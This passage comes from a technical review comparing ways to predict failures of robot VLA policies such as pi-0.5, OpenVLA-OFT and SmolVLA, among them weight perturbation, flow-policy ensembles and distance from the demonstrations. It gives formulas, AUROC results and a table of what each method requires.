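The main test ran pi-0.5 on 12 suites of 500 rollouts each from LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects, changes the surroundings or alters the objects' appearance. Five versions of the policy with perturbed weights gave an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the same variance formula applied to five ordinary samples. The perturbed weights did better in all 12 suites. Two versions reached 0.852, so one extra pass gave most of the benefit.

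The score is label-tuned, because the perturbation strength σ was chosen using labelled failures. In simulation, the best σ was 0.6 for pi-0.5 and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT. For a version of pi-0.5 fine-tuned on a real arm, the best σ was 0.1, and the AUROC fell to 0.40 when σ was 0.3. A setting from one robot may therefore be useless on another, even with the same kind of policy.

The OpenVLA-OFT result is still interesting because this policy always gives the same output for the same input, so resampling can't reveal uncertainty. Perturbing its weights gave an AUROC of 0.958 on ordinary LIBERO-10. That figure is probably optimistic, because the perturbation strength was the one that scored best on the same rollouts and the policy failed only 6% of the time.

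#### Ensembles of flow policies

A more direct approach is to train a second policy. For flow-matching policies, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* fine-tunes the same pretrained checkpoint twice on the same data in a different random order. It then compares the velocities that turn noise into actions, a measure it calls velocity-field disagreement:

Disagreement = average over steps of [s/(1 − s)] × |v₁(A_s, o) − v₂(A_s, o)|²

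Here s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished chunk, A_s is the partly formed chunk, and o is the observation. The program computes both policies' velocities at each point along the first policy's flow, then does the same along the second policy's flow. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.11 at s = 0.1, 1 at s = 0.5 and 9 at s = 0.9, so differences late in the flow count most.

The paper proves that, for exact velocity fields with the usual training paths, the continuous version of this sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies' distributions over chunks. In the earlier obstacle example, the score is therefore zero if both policies use each side equally often, and high if each policy has learned to use a different side.

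The two policies share a checkpoint and fine-tuning data. If both have learned the same mistake, they can agree on it, just as ten samples from a single model can.

The ensemble had an average balanced accuracy of 0.72 across Push-T (a simulated pushing task), LIBERO-Plus and three real tasks. The best competing score, a learned density of the observations, reached 0.64, and action-conditional entropy reached 0.61. The thresholds came from successful rollouts, so no method needed labelled failures.

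The real-robot tests also show what the extra computation buys:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Planning time compared with the policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four trained policies | 0.78 | 2.48 times |
| Two trained policies | 0.73 | 1.53 times |
| Two trained policies, cheapest setting | 0.70 | 1.19 times |
| One policy with random noise added to its weights | 0.68 | 1.17 times |

Adding noise to one policy's weights gives much of the benefit of a second policy without having to train one. This method scores 0.68 on the real tasks, 14 to 25 percentage points above STAC and action-conditional entropy.

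#### Distance from the demonstrations

Keller and colleagues avoid comparing policies altogether. The unfamiliarity scores from their experiments, described earlier, measure how well the demonstrations cover a new observation. A kernel k gives the similarity of two sets of features, from 1 if they are identical to almost 0 if they are far apart. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

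Here z is the new observation's features, Z is the demonstrations' features, K is the matrix of similarities between the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. With a single demonstration and λ = 0.001, the formula becomes 1 − k²/1.001, where k is the similarity between the new observation and the demonstration. The score is about 0.001 when the two are identical (k = 1), 0.75 when k = 0.5, and 1 when k = 0.

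This requires only one pass over the demonstrations and one matrix calculation, with no outcome labels or gradient training. One version reads features that the policy computes anyway, and it scored 500 starting scenes in 0.8 minutes on a graphics card. The other reruns most of the module that generates actions and took 8.9 minutes. Velocity-field disagreement took 38.8 minutes.

The method that needs less computation predicts failure about as well. Keller and colleagues altered the camera images, instructions and robot positions within each task and ran the policy from the altered starting scenes. The two unfamiliarity scores predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the ensemble.

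Scoring each input separately can also help locate a problem. When the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 cm, a score based only on the robot's state detected every case (AUROC 1.00), while scores for the whole policy reached only 0.50 to 0.62. The separate scores missed instructions about objects that weren't in the scene, because the words and the images were each familiar on their own. Scores for the whole policy detected this mismatch with AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00.

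These tests cover one small policy in one simulator. They show that the scores can detect unfamiliar inputs during a rollout, but not that an alarm based on them would sound before a failure.

### Do changed weights beat resampling?

These are the direct comparisons from the three papers. The weights are randomly perturbed in the first two rows and come from ensembles in the others.

| Test | Measure | Changed weights | Variance of samples | Entropy of samples |
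|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5, LIBERO-PRO | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| pi-0.5, real cup task | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Flow policies, simulated and real | Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | – | 0.61 |
| SmolVLA, between tasks | Rank correlation with failure | 0.75 | – | 0.43 |
| SmolVLA, within tasks | Gain from handing over uncertain cases | 0.07 | – | 0.06 |

In the last row, a stronger policy takes over the starting scenes where the robot is most uncertain. A value of 0 means this choice of scenes is no better than random, and 1 means it is perfect.

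The first row is the cleanest test because the perturbation method and the sample variance use the same formula on the same rollouts. A lead in all 12 suites is hard to attribute to chance, even though the suites share one policy and many tasks. The real cup task shows a difference in the same direction, but it had only 20 failures, and the 0.06 gap is about one standard error of either figure.

The advantage is less impressive in size. On LIBERO-PRO, switching the formula from variance to entropy recovers more than half of the gap without changing any weights, and entropy has the higher AUROC in six of the 12 suites. In several suites, ordinary sample variance also gives higher balanced accuracy than the perturbed weights.

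The ensemble comparisons show larger gaps, but they change both the source of disagreement and the way it is measured. Their entropy scores also use the grid that adjusts to the samples, which may put entropy at a disadvantage. Computing velocity-field disagreement and sample variance on the same rollouts would narrow down the cause of the larger gaps, but only a test that applies the same formula to both sources of disagreement could isolate it.

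Each LIBERO-PRO figure pools ten tasks of varying difficulty, with no stated correction for rollout length. Both problems also affect the competing scores, so they matter more for the absolute figures than for the ranking of methods. The SmolVLA results suggest that differences between tasks matter, because the ensemble's large advantage between tasks almost disappears within individual tasks.

The evidence therefore moderately supports the epistemic explanation. Changing the weights usually works better than resampling, as that explanation predicts, but the gain is small in the fairest comparison.

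Even that gain may reflect how fragile pi-0.5's image processing is rather than what the policy hasn't learned. The perturbations are random and equally strong whatever the demonstrations contained, so the variants aren't necessarily policies that the data could have produced. The perturbations also change how pi-0.5 processes the scene, so their effect may be much like that of adding noise to a photo before asking a VLM about it. Adding comparable noise to the camera images and computing the same variance would help separate the two explanations.

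### What each method needs

Every alarm in the next table also needs a threshold, usually set using held-out successful rollouts. The labels column lists only what the score itself requires.

| Method | Labels | Training or preparation | Extra passes per plan | Usable action formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence averaged over rewordings | None | None | 20 | Tokens, or any policy that reports a confidence |
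| Separate curve for each component | Successes and failures | Two numbers per component | None | One or more tokens per component |
| STAC | None | None | 255 in the original, 31 in *VLA-FAIL* | Overlapping chunks that can be sampled |
| One-sample consistency | None, if the smoothing is fixed in advance | None | None | Any overlapping chunks |
| Feature distance in *VLA-FAIL* | None | One pass over the fine-tuning data | One at most, run in parallel | Any, with access to internal features |
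| FIPER | Successes | A small novelty network | One for each extra sample | Any that can be sampled |
| Low-rank weight changes | Failures and successes, to set the strength | None | One to four | Continuous chunks, including fixed ones |
| Velocity-field disagreement | None | At least one more fine-tuned policy | A second policy's velocities, for one or more samples | Flow matching only |
| Distance from the demonstrations | None | One pass over the demonstrations and a matrix calculation | None, or most of one pass through the action module | Any with suitable internal features, tested only on flow matching |
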